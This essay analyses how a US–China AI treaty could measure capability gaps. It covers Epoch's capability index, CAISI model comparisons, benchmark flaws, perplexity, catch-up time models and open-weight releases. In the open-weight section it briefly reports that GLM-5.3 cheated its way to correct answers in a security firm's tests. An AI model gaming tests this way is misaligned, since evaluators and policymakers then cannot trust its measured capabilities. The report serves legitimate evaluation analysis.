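A score of 72 per cent on ARC-AGI gives a capability of 145.4 + 0.94/0.21, or about 150. Nobody knows the difficulties in advance, so Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best fit the scores.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. The method works despite the missing scores because the benchmarks have models in common. If a model was tested on both an old benchmark and a new one, its scores show how much harder the new one is. Results on the new benchmark can then be compared with those of older models tested only on the old one. Epoch AI later increased the number of benchmarks to 41, according to its *Overview*.

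The method's strengths for a treaty are that its code is public, so a suspicious government can rerun it, and that the calculation uses no information about a model's nationality, cost or release date. But somebody still has to choose the benchmarks, and the choice affects the result in ways that are easy to miss. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without changing the questions. A government that wanted more weight on coding could ask for the coding tests to be listed separately. China might also object that Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the methods paper and supplied two of its five authors.

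Epoch AI fits the index to all its data at once, so new results can also change the score of a model that nobody has retested. A treaty body would have to freeze a version of the index for each determination, or governments would argue about which month's figures applied.

### Reading the gap between two models

The Beijing company Moonshot released its open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro three days later. Epoch AI's table from May 2026 gives them these scores, alongside GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the previous August:

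| Model | ECI | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 155.8 to 167.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 148.4 to 159.3 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 146.4 to 157.6 |

GPT-5.5 Pro leads Kimi K2.6 by 7.8 points, slightly less than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The two models' intervals overlap between 155.8 and 159.3, so a state that wanted the trigger to fire might argue that the models could be equal.

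The overlap doesn't establish that, because what matters is the uncertainty of the gap, which depends on whether the two errors move together. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard errors of the two scores and ρ is the correlation between them, the standard error of the gap is

√(*s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2ρ*s*₁*s*₂).

Epoch AI publishes its ECI ranges as 90 per cent intervals. If these are 90 per cent intervals and roughly symmetrical, the standard errors are about 3.3 for Kimi K2.6 and 3.6 for GPT-5.5 Pro.

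| Correlation between the errors | 90% interval for the 7.8-point gap |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 to 15.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 to 13.4 |
| 0.8 | 4.2 to 11.3 |

GPT-5.5 Pro is clearly ahead if the errors in the two models' estimates are strongly shared, but the models could just about be equal if the errors are independent. The two published intervals are the same in either case.

The errors in the May table seem to be largely shared across models. Epoch fixes its scale by setting GPT-5 at 150, yet GPT-5's interval is nearly as wide as the others, and all three intervals extend about twice as far upward as downward. A plausible cause is uncertainty about the hardest benchmarks. Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests, on which few models had done well. Such an error would move all the strong models' scores in the same direction. It could also stretch the top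 of the scale, which would change the gap, so the errors are unlikely to be perfectly correlated.

Epoch's current method deals with part of this. It produces thousands of plausible versions of the whole index, each with GPT-5 fixed at 150 and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, so those two scores no longer have any uncertainty. A treaty body could subtract the score of one country's best model from that of another's in every version and report the range of the differences, which is the interval a treaty clause should refer to.

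The intervals depend heavily on how Epoch calculates them. One Epoch AI table gives OpenAI's o3 an ECI of 147.1, with a range of 145.3 to 148.5. The May table gives it almost the same score, 147.3, but a range about three times as wide, from 144.2 to 154.3.

That makes it dangerous to define parity as the absence of a statistically significant difference. Under that definition, poor measurement would produce a finding of parity, and a state that wanted the trigger to fire could argue for fewer tests. It is safer to require evidence that the gap is small. If the parties agreed on a margin of five points, for instance, the whole interval for the gap would have to lie below five. None of the three intervals above comes close to meeting that condition, and noisier measurement would make it harder to meet. This rule favours the leader when the evidence is weak, so followers would probably want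 a guarantee of thorough testing.

### Percentages and months

Many published estimates of the American lead are percentages. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between Chinese and American models at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate had fallen to about 3 per cent by October, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash.

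Neither article gives a formula for these figures, though The Next Web mentions the rankings on LiveBench, a public collection of benchmarks. The figures probably mean that the best Chinese score was 6 per cent, and later 3 per cent, below the best American one. If so, the percentage still depends on how hard the tests were. The table below applies the ECI formula to Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 Pro, using ARC-AGI's slope and three levels of difficulty. Only the middle level comes from a real benchmark.

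| Difficulty of the test | Kimi K2.6 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Kimi's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 98.9% | 99.8% | 1% |
| 145.4 | 79% | 95% | 17% |
| 165 | 6% | 23% | 76% |

The same two models are 1, 17 or 76 per cent apart, depending on the benchmark. If the percentage gap shrinks from one quarter to the next, the follower may be catching up, or the tests may only have become too easy for both.

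Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the best American model ahead by only 2.7 per cent in March, as China Daily reported. The figure compares Arena scores, according to Fortune (2026). Arena is a website where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Its ratings work like those of chess players, so only the difference between two ratings has a meaning. If the leader were rated 1,500, for example, a gap of 2.7 per cent would be about 40 points, and under the usual chess formula the leader would win about 56 per cent of the votes. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave the predicted votes unchanged but reduce the gap to 1.6 per cent.

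The ECI has the same problem, and Epoch AI warns that the index's absolute values mean nothing by themselves. Kimi K2.6's score is 5 per cent below GPT-5.5 Pro's. If Epoch had set its two reference models at 30 and 50 instead of 130 and 150, the gap would be 13 per cent. A treaty should therefore not use percentages of a score whose zero point is arbitrary.

Other sources express the lead as time. By comparing ECI scores with release dates, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Zhang Yaqin, who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, estimated two to three months in the China Daily article. In July, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the lead had seemingly shrunk to weeks after new releases from Moonshot and Alibaba. Of these figures, only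 Epoch's comes with a published calculation. Months are easier to interpret than percentages, but converting a score gap into months requires further assumptions about how fast each side is improving.

### The US government's comparisons

The most careful comparisons of Chinese and American models come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that it judged the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. Its staff chose the benchmarks before seeing the results. They ran the model on servers they rented, using DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check their setup. On multi-step tasks, CAISI gave all models the same budgets and the same surrounding software.

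| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% (partly estimated) |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| FrontierScience | Advanced science problems | 79% | 74% |
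| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | School competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | School competition mathematics | 99% | 96% |

CAISI combined the results using a simpler relative of the ECI formula, in which tasks differ in difficulty but all have the same slope. It gave equal weight to its five subject areas: hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, each with a margin of 28. A 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead multiplies them by about 14. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

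CAISI put DeepSeek's model about eight months behind the best American models, roughly level with GPT-5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, it looked about as good as American models only two months old. The choice of tests caused this disagreement, which is far larger than the statistical margins of error.

The table also suggests how a model can be eight months behind yet score only a few per cent lower on some tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro's average is 46 per cent below GPT-5.5's on the hacking challenges, PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, none of which DeepSeek had reported, but only 4 per cent below on the other six tests. Someone who looked mainly at public question-and-answer tests would therefore conclude that China had almost caught up.

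CAISI found a similar pattern two months later with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scored 42 per cent on PortBench, compared with 78 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 80 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On the three mathematics tests, all the models scored 95 per cent or more. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as an American model released six months earlier, and about as skilled at hacking as one released four months earlier. The release of GLM-5.2 had helped bring Bloomberg Intelligence's figure down to 6 per cent.

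A model can rank high in general capability but lag well behind on a dangerous skill, as Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, shows. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world soon after its release, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). In the same month, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested its ability to attack software. They gave it 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 did not build an attack that could run arbitrary code, the most serious kind, for any of the flaws, while the best models did so for 20 on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5.

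Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. Whether that counts as having the capability depends on what the parties fear. An attacker who can try repeatedly may need only one success, so an average would be the wrong statistic for a clause about misuse.

Kimi K3's capability had not changed by September, but it had fallen to ninth in the Artificial Analysis ranking because American companies had released newer models. A trigger based on rank would have been met in July but not in September. Requiring the result to hold for two half-yearly readings would have kept the July result from activating it.

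A treaty body would do well to copy CAISI's design, but CAISI itself could not be that body because it belongs to the government of one of the two main parties, and that government has intervened in its work. Khanna (2026), a letter from a senior Democrat in the House of Representatives to the Commerce Secretary, cites reports that the White House ousted two CAISI directors within months and that officials blocked CAISI from publishing model assessments. If officials can decide which comparisons are published, the published comparisons give a biased picture even if each one is honest.

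CAISI's best evidence comes from PortBench, which developers cannot have trained on because CAISI keeps it secret. That secrecy also makes it the hardest evidence for outsiders to check, so China would have to take the 44 per cent figure on trust. Neutral custodians could hold such tests for a treaty, but somebody would still have to satisfy both governments that the questions were fair.

### Errors that nobody intends

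Benchmark scores would be unreliable even if every developer were honest. Developers also have obvious reasons to distort them, and deliberate over-fitting to benchmarks is a large problem.

Saturation is a particular problem because it produces the same close scores as parity would. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch launched in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the revised set and Epoch declared the benchmark saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Under the logistic formula, a small gain in capability at that level raises the score by less than a tenth as much as it would at 50 per cent. Suppose a treaty signed in 2025 had defined parity as a gap of less than five percentage points on this test. Any country whose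 best model reached 93 per cent would now meet that definition, however far behind the leader it was on harder problems.

A test that is too hard also fails to separate strong models from weak ones. When ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, appeared in March 2026, all the frontier models scored below 1 per cent, and so did much weaker ones. The parties to a treaty could not use such scores to judge whether their models were equally capable. The essay *A benchmark is a sensor* describes a trade-off in test design. If all the questions are similarly difficult, the test is sensitive only in a narrow range of ability. If the difficulty varies widely, the test covers more models but has few questions at each level, so its results are noisier. The remedy is to add many questions and keep adding harder ones, which means that the parties must trust someone to write them.

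Contamination happens when test questions or their answers end up in a model's training data, often because the developer collected them from the web. The model may then reproduce a memorised answer instead of solving the problem. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74 per cent on the public SWE-Bench Verified but 44 per cent on the secret PortBench. That drop is consistent with contamination but doesn't prove it, because the two tests involve different work. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 also dropped, from 79 to 60 per cent. Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to benchmarks, which would make the gap look smaller than it is.

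A single score also doesn't show how uneven a model's skills are. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's models did better on SWE-Bench Verified than their overall scores predicted and worse on GeoBench, which involves interpreting images, while Google's tended to do the reverse. Two models could have the same ECI even though neither can do what the other does best. Epoch also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and hacking. A clause meant to respond to the spread of hacking skills should use a hacking index, even though its margin of error would be wider because it would be based on fewer tests. CAISI's interval for Kimi K3 was unusually wide because it came from a single benchmark.

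The way evaluators run a test can matter as much as the model. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, but 70.3 per cent in the standard one. ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified the perfect score, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent in the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). OpenAI's model is therefore about nine points behind Anthropic's when both use the standard setup, but 21 points ahead if its score from the adapted setup is used instead, and a government could cite either comparison without misstating the scores.

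Smaller choices also affect scores. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. CAISI also tested the American models with some safeguards switched off, which requires the developer's help, so that refusals would not lower their scores. GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent on the browser-attack test in one CAISI assessment and 24 per cent in another published about two weeks later. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) describes experiments by the evaluation group METR in which better prompting and tools made more difference than moving to a newer version of the model, at least on some many-step tasks.

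A treaty body could test every model with the same setup or let each developer supply its own. A common setup is easier to defend as fair, but it understates the capability of any model designed to work with a different one. Letting developers supply their own seems better for a diffusion trigger, because the parties want to know what a country can do with its model. Epoch does something similar when it publishes one ECI per model based on the model's best score on each benchmark. The treaty body would then need to limit spending per task, because a developer could otherwise raise its score by using more computing. It would also need to publish the result from the common setup alongside the best one.

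### Perplexity as a rival yardstick

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They wanted a way to pace development, but the same measure could also be used to test for parity between countries.

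Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads a passage and, before each new word or piece of a word, assigns a probability to every possible continuation. If *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the pieces that really came next, then

*perplexity* = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*).

A model that gave each correct piece of text a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing at random among eight options. Lower perplexity is better. Developers divide words into pieces differently, so comparing companies' models fairly requires converting the result into a figure per character or per byte.

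Comparing models by how well they predict text would reduce several of the difficulties with benchmarks. Nobody would have to write questions or grade answers. Evaluators could use text written after the models finished training, which would largely rule out contamination. Scores wouldn't bunch up at 100 per cent, although they would approach a floor, since no model can predict text perfectly. A long enough passage would make the statistical error very small.

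But the parties would have to agree on which text the models should predict. A Chinese model might predict Chinese newspapers better than an American model and English ones worse, and if the test mixed the two, the parties would have to negotiate how much weight each gets. Evaluators also need the probabilities a model assigns to the text. They can get these from any open-weight model, but for a closed one they depend on the developer to provide them.

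In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own perplexity figures on 4 December and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that developers can easily game it, and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned good results. This can make a model much better at programming or hacking without making it any better at predicting ordinary text.

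The first of these objections is especially serious for a parity test. Two countries' models could have the same perplexity even though one had had far more reinforcement learning and could carry out attacks that the other couldn't. A follower could also match the leader on practical tasks while its perplexity remained worse, in which case the treaty provision wouldn't be triggered even though the capability had spread. Perplexity might still help check benchmark results. If a follower reached parity on the benchmarks but predicted fresh text much less well than the leader, the treaty body would have a reason to look for contamination before making its determination.

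## Turning a capability gap into months

American AI companies lead their Chinese counterparts by six to nine months, Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November 2026. This could mean that China reaches each level six to nine months after the United States, or that China would draw level in six to nine months if the Americans stopped. The two claims can differ a lot, especially under a treaty, so a clause that refers to "the lag" has to specify which quantity it means. There are three candidates:

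- The capability gap is the difference between the leader's and the follower's scores on one date.
- The calendar lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's present level.
- The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped.

If two people are walking along a path, one ahead of the other, the gap is the distance between them. The calendar lag is how long ago the leader passed the follower's current position, and the catch-up time is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's current position. If both always walk at the same steady speed, the two times are equal, which may be why people rarely distinguish them. They differ once the follower's speed depends on having someone ahead.

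### A calendar lag from Epoch's scores

A calendar lag is the time between the leader first reaching a score and the follower matching it. The highest-scoring Chinese model in Epoch AI's May 2026 table was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, with an ECI of 151.6. The first model in the table to score at least that much was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with 153.45. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025 and Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, so the lag was 153 days, or about five months.

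The result depends heavily on the day chosen. The table below repeats the calculation for the day before Kimi K2.6 came out and for 23 April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro.

| Date in 2026 | Best Chinese model | Best American model | Capability gap | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 April | GLM-5.1 (149.9) | GPT-5.4 Pro (157.7) | 7.8 points | 255 days |
| 20 April | Kimi K2.6 (151.6) | GPT-5.4 Pro (157.7) | 6.1 points | 153 days |
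| 23 April | Kimi K2.6 (151.6) | GPT-5.5 Pro (159.4) | 7.8 points | 156 days |

The capability gap was the same on 19 April and 23 April, but the lag fell from 255 days to 156.

This is because the public frontier moves in steps. It rose by only 0.2 points between the releases of GPT-5 in August 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November, so a small difference in the follower's score can change the lag by months. If Kimi K2.6 had scored 1.6 points lower, GPT-5 would have been the first model to match it and the lag would have been 256 days. If it had scored 2.6 points higher, the lag would have been 74 days. Both scores are within Epoch AI's interval for Kimi K2.6.

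A treaty body could reduce this problem by averaging the lag over every day in a period, as Epoch AI does when it compares open-weight models with the frontier. It would still need a rule for when one model has caught up with another. Epoch's average lag for open-weight models in early 2026 is four months if a model only has to be plausibly as good as an earlier frontier model, but six if its estimated score has to be higher than that model's. This two-month difference is large for a treaty threshold that might be only a few months.

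Dividing the gap by the leader's speed gives a result that depends on when the speed is measured. The frontier rose by about 1.1 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 by 11 November. That is a rise of at least 2.2 points a month since April, if Epoch's later updates to the index have not shifted the scores much. A six-point gap equals five and a half months at the earlier speed and less than three at the later one. A leader that speeds up can therefore increase its lead in points while its lead in months shrinks.

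### Why catching up can take longer than the lag

No leader has stopped, so nobody has observed a catch-up time, and it has to be estimated from a model of how followers improve. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, assumes that a follower improves in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount *a* each month. Diffusion from the leader, for example through published methods or training on the leader's outputs, closes a fixed share δ of the gap *G* each month. The follower's speed is therefore *a* + δ*G*.

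Suppose the leader stops when the gap is *G*₀. The gap then shrinks at the follower's speed:

d*G*/d*t* = −(*a* + δ*G*).

Adding the constant *a*/δ to the gap gives a quantity that shrinks by the same proportion every month, so after *t* months

*G*(*t*) + *a*/δ = (*G*₀ + *a*/δ) e^(−δ*t*).

The follower catches up when *G*(*t*) is zero. Setting it to zero and dividing both sides by *a*/δ gives 1 = (1 + δ*G*₀/*a*) e^(−δ*T*\*), where *T*\* is the catch-up time. Taking logarithms then gives

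*T*\* = (1/δ) ln(1 + δ*G*₀/*a*).

To compare this with the calendar lag, suppose that the follower was keeping pace before the leader stopped. Both were moving at *a* + δ*G*₀, so the lag was *G*₀/(*a* + δ*G*₀). Let *u* = δ*G*₀/*a*, which is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops. Then

catch-up time / calendar lag = (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*.

The ratio approaches 1 as diffusion becomes negligible and rises as diffusion becomes more important. It equals 2 when *u* is about 3.9, meaning that diffusion supplies 80 per cent of the follower's progress and a six-month lag corresponds to a catch-up time of twelve months. The table shows how this happens, starting from a gap of 100 units.

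| Months since the leader stopped | Remaining gap | Follower's speed (units a month) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 59 | 11.2 |
| 6 | 31 | 7.5 |
| 9 | 12 | 5.0 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.4 |

At its original speed, the follower would have covered all 100 units in six months. But most of that speed came from copying, and as the gap closes there is less left to copy. By the end it is advancing only through its own research, at a fifth of its original speed.

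### Where the twelve months come from

The twelve-month catch-up is an assumption of Gan's model. Gan takes it and the six-month lag from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and then calculates how much diffusion would make the two figures consistent. The proposals give a range of four to eight months for the lag. With a twelve-month catch-up, a four-month lag implies that diffusion supplies 94 per cent of the follower's progress, and an eight-month lag implies 58 per cent. Gan describes the calibration as illustrative and the diffusion share as implied by the model, not directly measured.

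Gan's full model is more realistic than the formula because it includes the way research speeds up as chips accumulate and as AI systems help to develop their successors. In this version, diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress and closes 10.6 per cent of the gap each month. The follower's own research runs at 13 per cent of the leader's speed at the same level of capability. Gan assumes that doubling the speed of research takes four times the compute, so a developer with 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would work at this speed.

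That seems low for China. According to Bogaart and colleagues, about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Freedom Frequency also puts the American advantage at roughly seven to one. Under Gan's assumption, a follower with a seventh of the leader's compute would do its own research at 38 per cent of the leader's speed.

Gan also tests stronger followers that are still six months behind. Catch-up time falls to 9.1 months if the follower's own research runs at 27 per cent of the leader's speed, and to 7.6 months at 42 per cent. A follower with a seventh of the leader's compute would be between the two, at about eight months. A follower that has as much compute as the leader and does not rely on diffusion catches up in 4.4 months. This is less than six months because both countries have more chips than the leader had when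 it made the same progress.

A six-month calendar lag could therefore mean a catch-up time of 4.4 to 12 months. National totals are only a rough guide to which figure is right, since they don't show how much compute each country's best developers devote to research or how well they use it. But they suggest that 12 months is more likely to overstate than understate the American margin over China.

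### What happens to the measures in a pause

Suppose both countries keep their promise to stop developing more capable models. Gan assumes that the follower also stops adopting the leader's methods, so the capability gap stays the same. The calendar lag still grows by a month every month, because it is counted from the date when the leader passed the follower's current level. In Gan's full model, the catch-up time falls because the countries keep acquiring chips that a secret project could use.

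| Months since the pause began | Capability gap | Calendar lag | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | 6 months | 12.0 months |
| 6 | Unchanged | 12 months | 10.3 months |
| 12 | Unchanged | 18 months | 8.6 months |
| 18 | Unchanged | 24 months | 7.1 months |
| 24 | Unchanged | 30 months | 5.7 months |

After two years, one government could report that the follower was two and a half years behind, another that nothing had changed, and a third that the follower was less than six months from catching up, even though all three were describing the same two models.

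The simple formula explains most of the fall in the catch-up time. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so research speed doubles every twelve. Doubling *a* in the formula reduces the catch-up time from 12 months to 8.2, and doubling *a* again reduces it to 5.1, close to the full model's 8.6 and 5.7.

Compute may be growing more slowly than Gan assumes. Bogaart and colleagues report that quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity double every nine months. If the total also doubled every nine months, the simple formula would give a catch-up time of about 9.4 months after one year and 7.1 after two. The catch-up time would stop falling if the treaty also froze the follower's stock of chips. If a treaty restricts training but lets members keep building data centres, the time they have to respond to cheating keeps shrinking even while everyone complies.

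The measures behave differently under a common ceiling at the leader's level, because the follower may keep advancing until it catches up. The gap then closes as in the earlier table, where parity took twelve months. The calendar lag still rises at first, from six months at the start to about eight months after six months. By then the follower has closed more than two thirds of the gap, but the leader passed the follower's new level about eight months earlier.

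The definition of lag becomes a problem at parity. Suppose the follower catches up after the leader has made no progress for twelve months. If the lag is the time since the leader *first* reached the follower's level, it is twelve months on the day the two countries become equal, and it keeps growing afterwards. A clause triggered by a lag of less than three months would never take effect. Epoch AI avoids this by counting from the most recent date on which the frontier was no better than the follower's model, which gives a lag of zero at parity. The two rules give almost the same answer while the frontier is moving, so drafters could easily miss the difference.

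A treaty could also slow development without stopping it. Gan shows that if the leader advances at a constant speed *v*, the gap moves towards (*v* − *a*)/δ. With the numbers from the earlier table, halving the leader's speed would eventually reduce the gap by 63 per cent. The calendar lag would fall from 6 months to about 4.5, and the catch-up time from 12 months to about 6.8. This narrowing could set off a gap-based trigger as if capability were spreading rapidly, even though the follower had also slowed down. The follower never overtakes the leader as long as the leader advances at least as fast as the follower's own research.

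### Matching the measure to the clause

A clause meant to detect equality should use the capability gap. The gap compares what the two countries' models can do now, and it doesn't change just because time passes or someone buys chips. It is also the easiest of the three to observe, except when models are secret.

The gap is a poor warning that the parties are losing control, because it starts to close only after somebody has begun to advance. The parties need to know how long they would have to respond to a secret project, or to a country outside the treaty that was still developing AI. That is the catch-up time minus the time it takes to notice and respond. For example, if a follower began cheating after a year of the pause in the table, it would catch up in 8.6 months, so inspectors who needed ten months to find out would be too late.

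Existing proposals look slow by this standard. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice for withdrawal, which equals the catch-up time on the first day of Gan's pause and exceeds it every day after. Finke recommends four months, which would still be shorter than the catch-up time after two years, but by less than two months.

Gan also offers a way to estimate how short a catch-up time is too short. In his example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and nobody responds in time. If inspectors would discover a cheat at an average rate of *m* times a month, their chance of doing so within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). Cheating stops being worthwhile when *mw* reaches

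ln((3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)) = 0.383.

A country will spend no more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from the pause. Gan sets the cost at 27*m*, so *m* can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. The parties therefore need a window *w* of at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that after 18.9 months of the pause, and from then on the monitoring required would cost a country more than it gains from the pause.

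That date depends on numbers Gan chose. If the leader needs two months to restart its own development, the date is earlier, at month 10.9. Halving the cost of monitoring delays it to month 31.8, while doubling the cost makes the agreement not worthwhile even at the start. Gan acknowledges that no evidence supports the values behind the payoffs. The method is more useful than the result, because it shows that cheaper inspections let negotiators tolerate a shorter catch-up time.

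Catching up may also matter less than the example assumes. In Gan's calibration, a follower that cheats throughout a 36-month pause overtakes the paused leader. After the leader resumes work, however, it is still first to reach the model's end point, an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This is because the follower has nobody to copy once it is ahead, and its own research is slow. The catch-up time is therefore a good measure of lost control only if a temporary lead is dangerous in itself, for example because the follower could use it to carry out an attack.

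The larger obstacle is that inspectors cannot observe a catch-up time. It depends on the gap, the speed of the follower's own research and the rate of diffusion, and a government that disliked the estimate could dispute the last two indefinitely. For example, with a gap of 100 units and a six-month lag, lowering the diffusion share from 80 to 50 per cent shortens the catch-up time from twelve months to just over eight.

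The treaty body could instead monitor the follower's stock of chips, the part that changes during a pause and that inspectors can at least partly check. The parties could agree on an initial catch-up time when they sign, then require faster inspections, or a review of the whole agreement, each time that stock doubles. They would have to argue about diffusion only once, during the negotiations, instead of at every determination.

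The calendar lag suits neither purpose during a pause, because it grows while the time available for a response shrinks. Its inputs are fairly easy to obtain, since release dates are public and the scores are the same ones used to measure the gap. Before a treaty starts, while the frontier is still moving, the lag usefully describes how far apart the parties are and helps estimate the catch-up time.

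## Open-weight models as evidence of spread

A treaty body could track the best model that anyone can download instead of comparing countries. The trigger would take effect when that model reached an agreed level or came within an agreed distance of the frontier. BIS tried a version of this in the AI Diffusion Rule, although the rule compared training compute.

The main advantage of open-weight models as evidence is that anyone can check the results without the developer's permission. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and CAISI reported on the model's hacking skills on 17 September. Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, published its own tests twelve days later in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). In October, Epoch's researchers used the model to write working attacks on the Firefox browser, described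 in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026). The security firm Irregular also tested the model and found that it cheated to reach correct answers, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). A laboratory in China or Brazil could have run its own tests on the same weights.

A release also has a date, which is useful in a clause with deadlines, but companies often announce a model before they publish its weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. The clause should use the date the weights are published, because until then the model is no more widely available than a closed one.

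Publishing a model's weights is practically irreversible. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and that users can remove its safeguards. Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that seven providers were selling access to Kimi K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day Moonshot published it. NVIDIA has since published its own converted copy. These copies would remain even if Moonshot deleted the original files.

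A finding that the public can obtain a given level of capability therefore stays true, but a finding that open models are close to the frontier may stop being true if the frontier pulls ahead again. This favours a fixed threshold over one that moves with the frontier.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones range from about two months to ten. Epoch AI's first estimate based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in October 2025, covered models released since January 2023. For each score that a closed model had reached, Epoch measured how long open-weight models took to match it. The average was 3.5 months, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and the average capability gap was 7 points. Epoch counted an open-weight model as matching a closed one if the difference between their scores was not statistically significant.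 DeepSeek-V2, for example, scored 125 and counted as matching GPT-4, which had scored 126 about 14 months earlier.

In May 2026 Epoch AI measured the lag with a different method. For each day since 1 January, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the frontier model was not significantly better. It counted the frontier model as significantly better unless the open model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of Epoch's recalculations of the index. The average lag was four months, and the average gap was 8 points, with an interval of 7 to 11. Epoch describes the lag as slightly larger than before, but four months was within the October interval and the method had changed, so the two figures are weak evidence that open models were falling behind.

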